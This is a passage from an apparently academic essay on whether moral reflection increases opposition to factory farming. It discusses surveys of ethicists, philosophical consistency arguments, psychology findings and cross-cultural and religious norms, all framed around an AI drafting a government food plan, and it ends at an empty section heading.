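The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, but most of their disapproval was mild. They gave a worse average rating (3.4) to professors who don't consistently answer students' emails. Someone who thinks eating beef is slightly bad may not want the government to restrict it.

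The groups differed much less in what they ate. Ethicists were more likely to say they ate no mammals, but they were no less likely than other philosophers to have eaten one at their last evening meal. The last-meal question is probably more reliable because it leaves less room for flattering estimates. Of the professors who said they ate mammals once a week, 21% had done so the evening before, although that frequency would predict 14% at most.

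Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined this result with 16 other comparisons, such as how often philosophers answer emails or leave rubbish behind at conferences. Ethicists did the supposedly wrong thing 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, treat such results as a challenge to the idea that reasoning does much to change people's moral opinions and conduct. On meat, the challenge applies mainly to conduct, because ethicists' opinions differ from other people's.

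Diet may respond more to reflection than other behavior does. Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most issues, they too found no sign that studying ethics improves behavior, but ethicists held stricter views about vegetarianism and reported eating accordingly.

### Does more thought lead to more objection?

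Ethicists object to eating mammals more than other people do. If this is because they have thought harder about such questions, the public might object too after thinking as hard, and an AI could use ethicists' opinions to predict everyone's reflective view. But there are several other possible explanations for the difference.

Gender can't fully explain the difference between the groups, and they didn't differ in age. Among the philosophers and other professors in the survey, 55% of women and 37% of men rated eating mammals as bad, according to Schwitzgebel's blog post *young female philosophers must feel bad* (2010). If gender were the whole explanation, an all-female group would reach only 55%, less than the ethicists' 60%. It would differ from an all-male group by 18 points, but ethicists and professors outside philosophy differ by 41.

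Self-selection is harder to dismiss. Teenagers who already worry about animals may be more likely to study ethics, and philosophers who do may be more likely to specialise in it, in which case their concern came before the reflection. The classroom experiments suggest that self-selection is not the whole explanation, because students did not know when they enrolled which groups would discuss meat, and those who discussed it became more critical of eating it.

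Shared training could also matter. The gap between ethicists and professors outside philosophy is 41 points, and the gap between other philosophers and those professors is 26. Philosophers who don't specialise in ethics have presumably thought less about meat than ethicists have, but they took many of the same courses and work alongside the same vegetarian colleagues. Their training may have taught them to recognise good arguments or just which opinions philosophers respect, and the survey can't show which.

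*Meat Philosophy*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Schwitzgebel's finding that 81% of female philosophers born in 1960 or later said regularly eating mammals was morally bad. Yet 38% of them had eaten mammal meat at their previous evening meal, about the same share as among all survey respondents. This could mean that many had adopted their profession's opinion without much conviction, or equally that they were convinced but found it hard to eat differently from the people around them.

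Finally, 40% of the ethicists did not rate eating mammals as bad. If that many remain unpersuaded after years of professional reflection, more thought might not bring the public to agreement either. But the question didn't mention factory farming, so some of this minority may still object to it. A philosopher who eats only beef from cattle on pasture could consistently call eating mammals neutral and condemn factory farming.

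Schwitzgebel and colleagues report a widespread but imperfect consensus among philosophers who write about the subject that typical North Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. Philosophers who see nothing wrong with eating meat, however, have less reason to write about it.

Ethicists' opinions are therefore some evidence that reflection increases concern for animals, particularly since the classroom experiments support the same conclusion. But ethicists' opinions are poor evidence of how much concern would increase in the general population. Although 60% of ethicists object, an AI should not conclude from this that 60% of citizens would object after reflection.

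### From moral judgment to farming policy

The Riverside questionnaires asked whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, whether students planned to avoid it and whether they should feel guilty if they ate it. None of these questions was about the law, so a student could seem indifferent in her answers and still want the government to end factory farming. She might think, for example, that buying a burger isn't wrong because her purchase makes no difference to any animal.

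A citizens' assembly would give more direct evidence. In an assembly, members of the public chosen by lottery hear from experts and interest groups over several meetings, discuss what they hear, and recommend policies. An assembly on the food plan could include livestock farmers and people on low incomes as well as philosophy students, and its members would have to consider how a ban on sow stalls would affect each of them.

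Its recommendations would not come from moral reflection alone. Members might support a weaker rule than they think right because they expect parliament to reject a stronger one, or to reach a compromise. They could also follow one another, as the students who pledged seem to have done. The organisers choose the speakers and the question, and "How can farmers treat animals better?" invites different recommendations from "Should the country keep farming animals?"

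The government could reduce these problems by running several separate assemblies, with equally strong speakers for each side. If most of them recommended ending the use of sow stalls, the AI would have good evidence that citizens' reflective views support ending it. If one assembly wanted to close factory farms and another wanted cheaper pork, the result would depend too much on who took part. The AI should also look at members' private votes before and after the meetings, because a unanimous recommendation can hide the fact that some members gave in to the group.

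### When reflection favours meat

A person who notices that her diet conflicts with her concern for animals can also resolve the conflict by caring less. As the mind-denial experiments showed, people who expect to eat an animal tend to rate its mind slightly lower. Longer reflection would give them more time to find reasons for eating it, and a philosophy class might make them better at this.

On average, students in the classroom experiments became more concerned about animals, but some may have moved the other way. In the second experiment, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose by 0.63 points on the seven-point scale, and the published statistics imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the students became at least one point more accepting of such meat. Many of them may simply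 have answered a little differently the second time, as people often do on questionnaires. Without a control group, one can't tell how many really changed their minds.

The first experiment's lesson on its other topic, charity, may have backfired. Students who had read an argument for giving luxury spending to charity were less willing to avoid heavy spending on luxuries than students who had studied meat. They may have resented the criticism of how they live, or they may have better understood how much they would have to give up, in which case their answer was the more considered one. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think lessons on meat could backfire in the same way among students who are less ready for them.

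The survey of professors suggests that people don't always adjust their opinions to fit their diets. Among those who rated eating mammals as bad, 27% had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of those who rated it neutral or good. The difference could arise because people who disapprove of meat eat less of it, or because people who eat a lot of it come to approve of it.

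An AI can't dismiss every change of view in favour of eating meat as an excuse, or it would be deciding in advance what reflection must conclude. Someone might carefully decide that animals matter less than she had thought. One test is whether she applies her new principle where her diet isn't at stake. If she now says that confinement doesn't harm an animal with a simple mind, she should accept it for a dog whose mind is no richer than a pig's. If she refuses, she has not reached an equilibrium, and the AI has little reason to treat her new view of pigs as her reflective one. The same test applies to a student who condemns factory farming after the class. If his reason is that causing suffering for a trivial pleasure is always wrong, he should also apply it to fishing trips and horse races.

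## Whether ordinary moral beliefs already condemn factory farming

An AI drafting the food plan can't easily predict where years of moral reflection would lead citizens. Several philosophers think it wouldn't need to, because they believe most people already hold views that condemn factory farming but haven't noticed that they do.

They defend this view with consistency arguments, which start from things the listener already believes and draw a conclusion the listener hasn't accepted. Such an argument may add facts, such as how farmers keep pigs, but it doesn't add any disputed moral theory. The listener needn't agree that animals have rights, or that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's.

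### Four arguments from shared beliefs

James Rachels, whose article the Californian students read, gives a short version in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and ethics* (1998). Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Causing suffering is wrong without a sufficient justification.
2. Factory farms make animals suffer considerably.
3. People could easily feed themselves without these animals, so their only reason for eating them seems to be the taste.
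4. Enjoying the taste doesn't justify the suffering.
5. So producing and eating this meat is wrong.

Rachels credits the argument to Peter Singer and says it convinced him to become a vegetarian. Few people reject the opening principle, and the claim about suffering is hardly more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, nobody in the current philosophical debate who accepts that animals can feel denies that industrial farms make them suffer. The disagreement is about what counts as a sufficient justification for causing that suffering.

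Engel (2016), in *The Commonsense Case for Ethical Vegetarianism*, extends the argument to killing animals and paying others to harm them. He imagines adopting a puppy, pulling out its teeth, keeping it in a crate too small to turn round in, and slaughtering it for meat. He then imagines doing the same for a squeamish customer who pays him. Readers who condemn both him and the customer, he argues, already accept that it is wrong to harm, abuse or kill an animal, or make it suffer, for no good reason, and wrong to pay someone else to do so. All meat production harms and kills animals. Engel sees no good reason for this when equally nutritious plant foods are available, so he concludes that buying meat is wrong in those circumstances. He exempts people who would starve without meat.

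Engel's shorter *Why You Are Committed to the Immorality of Eating Meat* also lists beliefs people hold about themselves, such as that they would help reduce the world's suffering if it took very little effort. A reader who rejects his conclusion may therefore have to give up a flattering belief about herself.

The phrase "for no good reason" makes Engel's principles easy to accept, because readers can supply their own idea of a good reason. Engel defines a good reason as one weighty enough to override the animal's most significant interests, and someone who accepted the principles may never have agreed to that definition. He quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends the use of animals, as saying that everyone condemns gratuitous suffering, but Carruthers says in the same passage that opinions differ on what is necessary.

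Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, avoids this problem with a story. A car accident leaves a man called Fred unable to enjoy chocolate. The only remedy is a hormone that puppies produce when they suffer severely for a long time. Fred keeps 26 puppies in small wire cages in his basement, cuts off their noses and paws without anaesthetic, and butchers each one after 26 weeks. Each puppy yields a week's supply of the hormone. He isn't a sadist, and he would gladly use another method if one existed.

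Nearly everyone condemns Fred, so they don't think pleasure in food can justify making puppies suffer like this. Norcross argues that people who knowingly buy meat from factory farms act wrongly too, unless some morally relevant difference separates them from Fred. Leaving the work to others doesn't excuse shoppers, since Fred would be no better if he hired someone. The fact that farmers only foresee the suffering, and don't aim at it, doesn't help either. When Norcross changes the story so that the puppies' pain is only a side effect of making the hormone, Fred seems just as bad.

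In *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis*, DeGrazia (2009) assumes only that animals have some moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. He describes a pigeon shoot held in Hegins, Pennsylvania, until 1998, where participants killed wounded birds by stamping on them or tearing off their heads. He thinks the obvious explanation for why this was wrong is that it wronged the pigeons. Anyone who agrees should also accept that causing animals extensive, unnecessary harm is wrong, even if they think humans matter far more.

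### Whether one buyer makes a difference

A shopper may condemn factory farms and still say that no chicken will be better off if she stops buying chicken, because the industry is too big to notice. Norcross replies with a calculation. Suppose each person eats 25 chickens a year, and producers cut output only when another 10,000 people give up chicken. One person then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut of 250,000 chickens a year. In general, if the threshold is *n* people and each eats *c* chickens, the expected effect of one person giving up chicken is

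(1/*n*) × (*n* × *c*) = *c*

The size of the threshold cancels out, so on average she spares the 25 chickens she would have eaten.

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), Mark Budolfson disputes the 1/*n* because supply chains contain slack. If a supermarket throws away some unsold chickens every week, one fewer sale usually means one more chicken in the bin. Her purchase matters only if sales are close to the point where the shop changes its order, and she may have good reason to think they aren't. Her expected effect could then be far smaller than 25 chickens.

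A defender of the calculation can reply that someone must sometimes be near that point, or production would never follow demand. A shopper who doesn't know where sales stand should expect the average effect, so Budolfson's objection depends on how much she knows about the supply chain. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the economists Norwood and Lusk estimated that buying one pound less chicken reduces production by 0.76 pounds on average, and buying one pound less of eggs reduces it by 0.91 pounds. The reductions are less than a pound because lower demand lowers prices, and other people then buy more. But these are averages for a whole market, and Budolfson argues that an average can mislead an individual buyer.

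Other replies don't depend on how much difference one buyer makes. In another of Norcross's stories, a restaurant in Alabama serves a delicious chocolate mousse containing the puppy hormone. The hormone industry is too large for one diner to affect, but a decent person who knew how producers made the hormone would still refuse a second helping. DeGrazia compares buying meat with recycling and voting, where people think they should do their part although one person's contribution hardly matters. He proposes that people make every reasonable effort not to fund practices that cause extensive, unnecessary harm.

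The objection is weak when applied to the food plan. It excuses the shopper because she controls so few chickens, but a government's farming rules apply to all of them. Voters such as Anna, the egg buyer in the earlier example, also make choices that affect every hen.

### Whether the suffering is necessary

Many people say some animal suffering is necessary to feed people. Most citizens of rich countries don't need meat to stay alive, so the claim is usually about health, jobs, prices or enjoyment.

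DeGrazia cites the American Dietetic Association's position that appropriately planned vegetarian diets are nutritionally adequate. Engel argues that they are healthier than diets with meat, citing some studies that are decades old and examples of vegetarian athletes, but his main argument doesn't depend on this stronger claim. A case against factory farming doesn't even require vegetarian diets to be adequate, because people could eat meat from other farms, which is at least as nutritious.

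Closing factory farms would also eliminate jobs and damage local economies. DeGrazia replies that people would suffer this harm once, whereas the harm to animals continues for as long as the farms do. He adds that factory farming also harms people through pollution and health risks. These are good reasons to think a country could gain overall, but they don't show who should pay for the change. The food plan would have to specify that, for example by including compensation for farmers.

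Enjoyment and tradition seem to be weaker justifications. DeGrazia thinks vegetarians lose only a little pleasure, since they can keep eating many of the foods they already like. He also thinks long use doesn't justify a harmful custom. But these arguments are mostly about taste, and the main benefit shoppers get from factory farming is a lower price. To most people, a chicken raised outdoors tastes at least as good as a factory-farmed one.

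In a fairer version of the case, therefore, Fred could get the hormone from puppies that live well, at three times the price. Most readers would probably still tell him to pay the higher price or go without. They might hesitate if he were poor and the product were a staple food that his children ate every day. Engel points out that beans and grains cost less than meat, which answers much of the worry about nutrition. But a cheap roast chicken may still matter to a family that can afford few other pleasures.

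Someone can therefore believe, without contradicting herself, that unnecessary suffering is wrong and that cheap meat for millions of people is a good enough reason for the suffering of farmed animals. To show a contradiction, the philosophers need her verdict on Fred, and they need that verdict to apply to chickens as well as puppies.

### Whether species makes the difference

Norcross doubts that any relevant trait makes puppies matter more than chickens and pigs, because pigs may be as intelligent as dogs. Choosing especially stupid and disloyal puppies would not excuse Fred either. It may be more honest to say that people simply care more about puppies. Before the 2002 World Cup, several England footballers protested to the South Korean government about the treatment of dogs and cats raised for food, but they did not protest about factory farms in England. But if people's feelings determined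 which animals matter, Fred would do nothing wrong in a country where few people cared about dogs.

Humans might still have a special status, which the philosophers Bonnie Steinbock, Mary Anne Warren and Carl Cohen base on abilities such as moral reasoning. A well-known objection is that some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack these abilities. Cohen answers that what matters is the kind of being someone is, and that moral judgment is characteristic of humans as a kind. Norcross finds this as strange as convicting an innocent man because most of the other men on trial are guilty. He also thinks the emphasis on reasoning confuses having duties with mattering morally. In his view, the ability to reason morally explains why humans have duties and dogs don't, but a being needs only the capacity to suffer for its suffering to matter.

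In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), Shelly Kagan suggests instead that most people who favour humans really care about persons, meaning beings who are self-aware and can plan their lives. To cover humans with severe disabilities, he considers the view that beings who could have been persons also count for more.

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), sees no need to find such a trait. He thinks being human can itself be a reason to care about someone, because people have to judge the world from a human point of view. He imagines wise, well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without humans. Williams thinks it would be natural to ask a human who agreed with them which side he was on.

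Critics reply that people could defend loyalty to a race in the same way. Williams could answer that racists usually feel they need a further justification, such as an invented claim about intelligence, whereas people rarely feel they need one for saving a child before a dog. This shows that loyalty to humans is deeply rooted, but not that it is right.

Even if Williams or Kagan is correct, the case against factory farming largely holds. Putting a child before a dog in an emergency is very different from keeping a hen in a cage all her life to make eggs cheaper. A person can give a hen's interests a small fraction of the weight they give a human's and still think a lifetime of confinement outweighs a small saving. Norcross notes that Steinbock and Warren both believe people must take animals' interests seriously.

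The philosopher Michael Huemer uses arithmetic to show that giving animal suffering even a little weight is enough to condemn factory farming. He starts with 56 billion animals killed each year, an older figure than the one given earlier. If there is only a 1% chance that animal suffering matters in the relevant way, and if it would then matter 1% as much as human suffering, factory farming would be comparable to torturing 5.6 million people a year. This is less of a consistency argument than the others, because it adds up small amounts of suffering across billions of animals and multiplies them by small probabilities, and many people don't reason about right and wrong that way.

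Rejecting DeGrazia's argument altogether requires denying that animals' interests matter in themselves. Carruthers takes this position. A related view is that morality is an agreement for mutual benefit, which animals can't join. On such views, cruelty to animals is wrong only because of its effects on people, for example by making the cruel person more likely to hurt someone. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that beating a pet would then be fine if it had no such effects. Few people believe that, so most people could avoid the conclusion about factory farming this way only by giving up another of their beliefs.

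### What psychologists have found

Philosophers usually support claims about what "everyone" believes with examples, but Lucius Caviola and colleagues have tested whether ordinary people hold some of these beliefs. In *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2019), Caviola, Everett and Faber developed a questionnaire that measures speciesism. People's scores differed widely and stayed stable over four weeks. The scores also helped to predict donations to animal charities and food choices. Higher scorers tended to show more racism and sexism, though this correlation doesn't show that speciesism is a moral mistake.

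Another set of studies, *Humans First* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022), examined why people rank humans above animals. Most participants put humans first, even over animals described as having equal or greater mental capacities. That counts against Kagan's account as a description of most people, though his view could still be right. Participants did give weight to mental capacities, but more when judging animals than when judging humans. Many also thought that members of any species should favour their own, which resembles Williams's idea of loyalty more than a belief that humans are objectively superior.

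*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2021) reports the result that matters most for consistency arguments. Participants were more willing to harm a few animals to save a larger number of animals than to do the same with humans. They treated humans as having something like a right not to be used, but were readier to weigh harms against benefits for animals. They were less reluctant to harm pigs than dogs.

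So people may condemn Fred partly because his victims are dogs, and may be more lenient about pigs. Someone who weighs harms against benefits when animals are involved can also consistently accept some suffering on farms. But in these dilemmas, the harm saved other animals' lives, which is a much better reason than a cheaper meal. The studies show that people accept some trade-offs with animals, but not whether they would accept animal suffering for cheaper food. The surveys described earlier, in which large majorities of Americans disapproved of common farming practices, suggest that many would reject this trade-off once they understood what it involved.

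### Which belief should go

Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to torment puppies for a better dessert, that factory farming is not relevantly different, and that there is nothing wrong with factory farming. At least one of these beliefs is false, but she can't work out which from logic alone.

Norcross expects someone who condemns tormenting puppies but accepts factory farming to change her mind about factory farming. He admits that she could instead start from her confidence that factory farming is fine and conclude that tormenting puppies is fine too. He calls this reply the Texan's challenge, and reports that people have responded to his paper by describing their reluctance to torment puppies as mere sentiment. An essay published by the Prindle Institute makes a similar argument about killing, reasoning that since it isn't wrong to eat cows and chickens, it isn't wrong to eat dogs.

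There are better reasons to keep the belief against cruelty. Hardly anyone benefits from condemning Fred, whereas most people benefit from believing that the meat they buy is acceptable, which gives them a motive to believe it whether or not it is true. Their belief about meat also often depends on the factual error, common in the 2017 poll, that farmers treat most farmed animals well. People can correct that error without changing any moral principle.

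Giving up the belief against cruelty would also affect much more than food. She would need another explanation of why it is wrong to kick a dog or to tear the heads off wounded pigeons. Changing her mind about factory farming would make her food more expensive, but she could keep the rest of her moral beliefs.

The best argument for the other side is that people can be more certain of a particular judgment than of any general principle. A woman may be certain that her parents did nothing monstrous when they served chicken every Sunday, and may reasonably distrust an argument that compares them with Fred. But she can stay certain of this and still condemn the farm the chicken came from. Abbate, in *Meat Eating and Responsibility*, argues that social pressure and ingrained habits partly excuse people who buy meat from factory farms, while someone who tortures puppies acts against his culture's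 norms. If so, some of the horror at Fred is a reaction to his character, and some people who believe they are convinced that eating meat is fine may actually be convinced that meat eaters aren't bad people.

These considerations favour the belief against cruelty, but they are moral arguments and don't show what citizens think. An AI that recorded every opponent of cruelty as an opponent of factory farming would be deciding for them how to revise their beliefs. It could instead describe the conflict to a sample of citizens, tell them how farms operate, and ask which belief they would give up. Some might keep both by deciding that people owe more to dogs than to pigs, though reflective equilibrium would require them to apply their reason for this to other cases too.

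### From factory farming to all farming

Someone who accepts these arguments might still eat meat from humane farms. If factory farming is wrong because of the suffering, then a farm where animals live well and die painlessly should be acceptable. Norcross directs his argument at factory farms, but Spelman (2020), in *Against Eating Humanely-Raised Meat*, reuses the example of Fred's basement to argue against humanely raised meat as well. DeGrazia claims to have established his conclusion about factory farms "beyond reasonable doubt", but calls his conclusion about traditional family farms only very likely.

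| Argument | What the listener has to accept | What would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Norcross | Fred acts wrongly, and no relevant difference separates him from shoppers | Knowingly buying meat from factory farms |
| DeGrazia, weaker conclusion | Animals have some moral status | Buying meat, eggs or milk from factory farms |
| DeGrazia, stronger conclusion | The harms on family farms, including death, are also extensive and unnecessary | Buying these products from family farms too |
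| Engel | Taste, price and convenience are not good reasons to kill an animal | Buying almost any meat where good plant foods are available |

Engel and DeGrazia reply that real farms fall short of the humane ideal. In the United States, according to Engel, producers can call birds "free range" if they have access to the outdoors, however small the yard. Traditional farmers also castrate and brand animals without anaesthetic, and most animals from such farms go through the same stressful transport and slaughter as other farmed animals. These are objections to particular practices, and better rules could end many of those practices.

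Even a meat farm that treats its animals well harms them by killing them. DeGrazia argues that death harms an animal with a good life by depriving it of good experiences it would have had, though less than it harms a person. Defenders of humane farming answer that the animal would never have lived if farmers had not bred it for food. DeGrazia replies that nobody has a duty to create happy animals, but that once an animal exists, people shouldn't harm it unnecessarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related defence, on which animals get food and protection in return for their early deaths, and points out that nobody would accept this bargain for humans bred to supply organs. That reply persuades only people who think killing animals and killing humans are similar enough to compare.

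Stuart Rachels (2011), in *Vegetarianism*, opposes humane killing on the grounds that nobody knows which creatures have a right to life. Engel relies instead on the belief that killing an animal is worse than killing a plant when other things are equal. But other things aren't equal for most meat eaters, because they prefer the taste of lamb to lentils, so Engel has to argue again that taste is too trivial to count.

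So the stronger conclusion depends on beliefs that fewer people hold. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Vegetarianism and Veganism* that many philosophers think raising and killing animals for food is usually wrong. But only 16% of Americans supported a slaughterhouse ban in Rethink Priorities' larger survey. Most people seem to think that food is a good enough reason to kill an animal, but not to make it suffer severely all its life. An AI could fairly tell ministers that common beliefs about cruelty count against cages and sow stalls, but not that common beliefs count against livestock farming as a whole.

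Even the weaker conclusion would change the food plan a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there isn't enough pasture for all the animals now on industrial farms. Citizens who want only to end factory farming would still have to eat much less meat, or pay for indoor farms that give each animal far more space.

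## How norms about using animals differ between cultures and religions

Most of the evidence so far about what people believe comes from the United States and Europe. But a company could sell the same food-planning AI to governments in Denmark, India, Pakistan and Brazil. If people in these countries disagree about how to treat farm animals, someone has to choose whose attitudes the AI follows in each place.

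### What people in different countries tell pollsters

The Eurobarometer is the European Union's regular poll of its citizens. For the European Commission's *Attitudes des Européens à l'égard du bien-être animal* (2023), interviewers questioned 26,376 people across all 27 member states in March 2023, nearly all of them face to face. Of these, 91% said it was important to protect farm animals' welfare so that they have decent living conditions. Hardly anyone would say that decent conditions don't matter, so we learn little from this answer. Countries differ more when the question names a policy or a practice.

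| Opinion | EU average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| My country should protect farm animals better | 84% | Cyprus, 95% | Romania, 69% |
| Improving welfare in slaughterhouses is important | 88% | Luxembourg, 97% | Latvia, 62% |
| Live animals should spend less time in transport | 83% | Luxembourg, 92% | Bulgaria, 54% |
| Killing day-old male chicks is unacceptable | 75% | Luxembourg, 87% | Slovakia, 48% |

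The 75% who object to killing chicks include 25% who would accept it if the chicks had a clear use, such as feeding birds of prey. Nearly six in ten Europeans wanted to ban fur farming, but in nine countries, including Denmark and Poland, the most common answer was to keep the farms under EU welfare rules.

Riuzzi, Contiero and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-economic analysis of the EU citizens' attitudes toward farmed animal welfare*, grouped respondents by their answers to 12 of the questions. About 74% of the sample fell into groups concerned about at least ten of the 12 topics, and 6% into groups concerned about three or fewer. This may slightly overstate concern, because one question asked whether shops already offer enough welfare-friendly food, and the researchers counted "yes" as a positive answer, though someone who says yes may be content with the current selection.

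Concern for animals is also common outside Europe. Sinclair, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *International perceptions of animals and the importance of their welfare*, surveyed 4,291 people in 14 countries, including Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sudan. Of these, 87% agreed that the welfare of farmed animals in their country was important to them, and 89% agreed that laws protecting animals were important. Support for such laws was lowest in Bangladesh, at 78%. These figures suggest that concern for animals is not limited to rich countries.

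The reasons for caring may differ, though. In Bangladesh and Sudan, people were about ten percentage points more likely to say that the welfare of farmed animals is important than to say the same of pets. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that families who live by farming depend on healthy animals. A man whose income comes from three goats has good reason to keep them well, whether or not he thinks they matter for their own sake. In the survey, his answer would look the same as that of a Londoner who doesn't depend on goats but feels sorry for them.

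Many people in India follow norms about which animals they may eat. Pew Research Center (2021) found that about four in ten Indian adults call themselves vegetarian. About eight in ten limit meat in some way, for example by avoiding certain kinds or eating none on certain days. Interviewers spoke to 29,999 adults in 17 languages, according to IDR's *How India thinks about religion* (2021). The share who restrict meat ranged from 66% among Christians to 97% among Jains.

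In a survey reported by Quartz, almost three quarters of Hindus said that a person who eats beef cannot be Hindu, while they were roughly split over whether a person who doesn't believe in God can be. Diet is clearly important to religious identity in India. But a Hindu may avoid beef to honour the cow, to stay pure or to distinguish herself from her Muslim neighbours, and none of these reasons implies a view on how farmers should keep chickens.

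### Why the figures are hard to compare

People in different countries may not have understood the questions in the same way. In China, 30% of participants told Sinclair and colleagues that they didn't know what "animal welfare" meant, and in Bangladesh only 42% said they knew. The researchers read everyone a definition, but participants who first heard of the idea from an interviewer had little time to form a view about it. The researchers also had to replace "animal welfare friendly products" with "products kinder to animals", because some countries have no such category of products.

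The samples differ too. Sinclair and colleagues approached people in public places in most countries, but recruited Brazilians through Instagram, and Americans and Britons through a website that pays people for small tasks. They offered the survey only in English in Nigeria and the Philippines. In Australia, 91% of their participants called farmed animals' welfare important, whereas an earlier Australian study had found 70% neutral and 10% concerned. The difference may be partly because the newer sample had too many vegetarians and the older one too many meat eaters.

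*Exploring Public Support for Farmed Animal Welfare Policy and Advocacy* (Bryant, Hopwood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed an online panel of 20,802 people in 23 countries, none of them in Africa. It found that countries whose citizens support animal welfare more strongly tend to have stronger farm animal laws. But the Indian participants reported an average of 15.6 years of education and the Dutch participants 9.6, although Dutch people on average have had far more schooling than Indians. The panel probably reached mainly educated Indians, and some Dutch participants probably didn't count their years at primary school. If people can interpret a question about schooling differently, they may also disagree about what it means to treat an animal "well".

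People in some countries also agree with survey statements more readily, or choose the ends of a scale more often. In Sinclair's survey, Chileans gave the most favourable answers to questions about farmed animals, pets, laws and prices. This may be because they care most about animals or because they tend to answer more emphatically.

Comparing each person's answers with one another avoids much of this problem. On a seven-point scale, Muslim participants rated the importance of dogs' welfare at 4.9 on average and that of pigs' welfare at 3.8. A habit of agreeing would raise both numbers, so the difference is probably real. But religion alone doesn't explain the difference. Participants in Pakistan did not, on average, consider dogs' welfare important, but Sinclair and colleagues did not find this in Malaysia, which also has a Muslim majority.

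### Norms about killing, suffering and species

Religious rules may restrict killing animals, making them suffer, or eating particular species. A tradition can be strict about one of these and lenient about another. If everyone in a country avoids pork, farmers there won't keep sows in stalls, but they may still crowd chickens into sheds.

Jainism has the strictest rules against killing, and non-harm (*ahimsa*) is its first vow. Jain monks and nuns try not to injure even insects. Many lay Jains avoid meat, and also root vegetables, because pulling up the root kills the whole plant. Most have traditionally drunk milk, but some now argue for veganism because modern dairies take calves from their mothers and send cows to slaughter when they produce less milk.

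Hindu texts also praise non-harm, but they differ on eating meat. The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient legal text, permits meat from ritual sacrifices but also blames everyone who takes part in killing an animal, including the cook and the eater. Hindus today disagree about animal sacrifice, which some temples still practise. Reverence for the cow applies to one species and can conflict with concern about suffering. Where the law forbids slaughtering cows, farmers who can't afford to feed an old cow may abandon her.

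Buddhists undertake not to kill living beings, but many eat meat. In the *Jivaka Sutta*, an early scripture, the Buddha allows monks to accept meat unless they have seen, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for them. The *Lankavatara Sutra*, which is influential in East Asia, rejects this exception and condemns all meat eating. A supermarket shopper could appeal to the *Jivaka Sutta*, since nobody killed the chicken specifically for her. But early scriptures also list trading in meat among the occupations a lay Buddhist should avoid, so her defence would not extend to a Buddhist who sold her the chicken.

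Jewish law permits killing animals for food but requires the slaughterer to cut the throat with a perfectly smooth blade. It also forbids causing animals unnecessary pain, and rabbis have argued for centuries about what makes pain necessary. In the sixteenth century, Moses Isserles allowed people to hurt animals for medicine or other human needs, but added that people avoid plucking feathers from live geese because it is cruel. In 1982, Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, ruled against keeping calves in cramped stalls on a poor diet just to make their meat whiter.

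Islamic law permits eating meat but forbids pork and requires care in slaughter. In a well-known saying, Muhammad tells the slaughterer to sharpen his knife and spare the animal suffering. In another, a woman goes to hell for starving a cat. Muslim scholars disagree about whether a slaughterer may stun the animal first. The imam Al-Hafiz Masri argued in *Animals in Islam* (1989) that kindness must cover how animals live as well as how they die, so that correct slaughter doesn't make up for cruelty on the farm.

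In the Bible, God gives humans dominion over animals and, after the flood, permission to eat meat. Thomas Aquinas thought cruelty to animals was wrong mainly because it makes people crueller to one another. Other Christians read dominion as stewardship, a duty to look after what belongs to God, as Pope Francis did in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*. The Catholic catechism permits using animals for food and clothing but condemns making them suffer or die "needlessly".

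Many Indigenous hunting peoples think of hunting as an exchange. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy reports that for Kluane hunters in Canada's Yukon, animals give themselves to people, who owe them respect in return. Hunters meet this obligation by using the meat and not mocking the animal. Kluane people object to catch-and-release fishing, which many anglers consider kinder than killing, because it makes a toy of a fish that has offered itself. But Indigenous people draw different conclusions from such traditions. The Mi'kmaq scholar Margaret Robinson argues that her people's legends, which treat animals as relatives and express regret at killing them, can support a vegan diet where hunting is no longer necessary.

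These traditions developed before factory farming. Believers can extend the old rules to it, as Feinstein and Masri did, but others may extend them differently, and an AI can't find the answer by looking up scripture.

### Whether the meat paradox appears elsewhere

If people everywhere felt a conflict between eating animals and caring about them, that would suggest a shared concern despite their different rules. Tian, Hilton and Becker (2016), in *Confronting the meat paradox in different cultural contexts*, tested Chinese and French participants in two studies, one about producing meat and the other about eating it. When thinking about where meat comes from, the French participants used strategies to reduce dissonance more than the Chinese participants did. The researchers suggest that industrial slaughter has separated the French more thoroughly from the animals they eat, so being reminded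 of the connection shocks them more.

In an experiment by Kunst and Haugestad, a picture of a roasted pig with its head still on produced more disgust and empathy in Americans than in Ecuadorians, who may be more used to seeing whole animals as food. If familiarity explains the difference, Ecuadorians may have accepted that meat comes from animals and feel no conflict about it, or repeated exposure may have dulled a concern they once had.

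Researchers who interviewed people aged 23 to 45 in Australia and India heard similar justifications for using animals in both countries, such as the belief that humans rank above animals. Australians knew more about the ethical objections to industrial farming, and many said they had cut down on meat or switched to kinder products. In India, where butchers still kill animals in open markets, some people instead described distancing themselves or going numb. Such interviews can show that some people in both countries feel conflicted, but not how many.

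The meat paradox is not purely Western, but its form depends on whether people see animals being slaughtered. An AI that treated guilt as evidence of concern would find more guilt in countries that hide their slaughterhouses, but it would be wrong to conclude that people there care more about animals.

### Whether people everywhere put humans first

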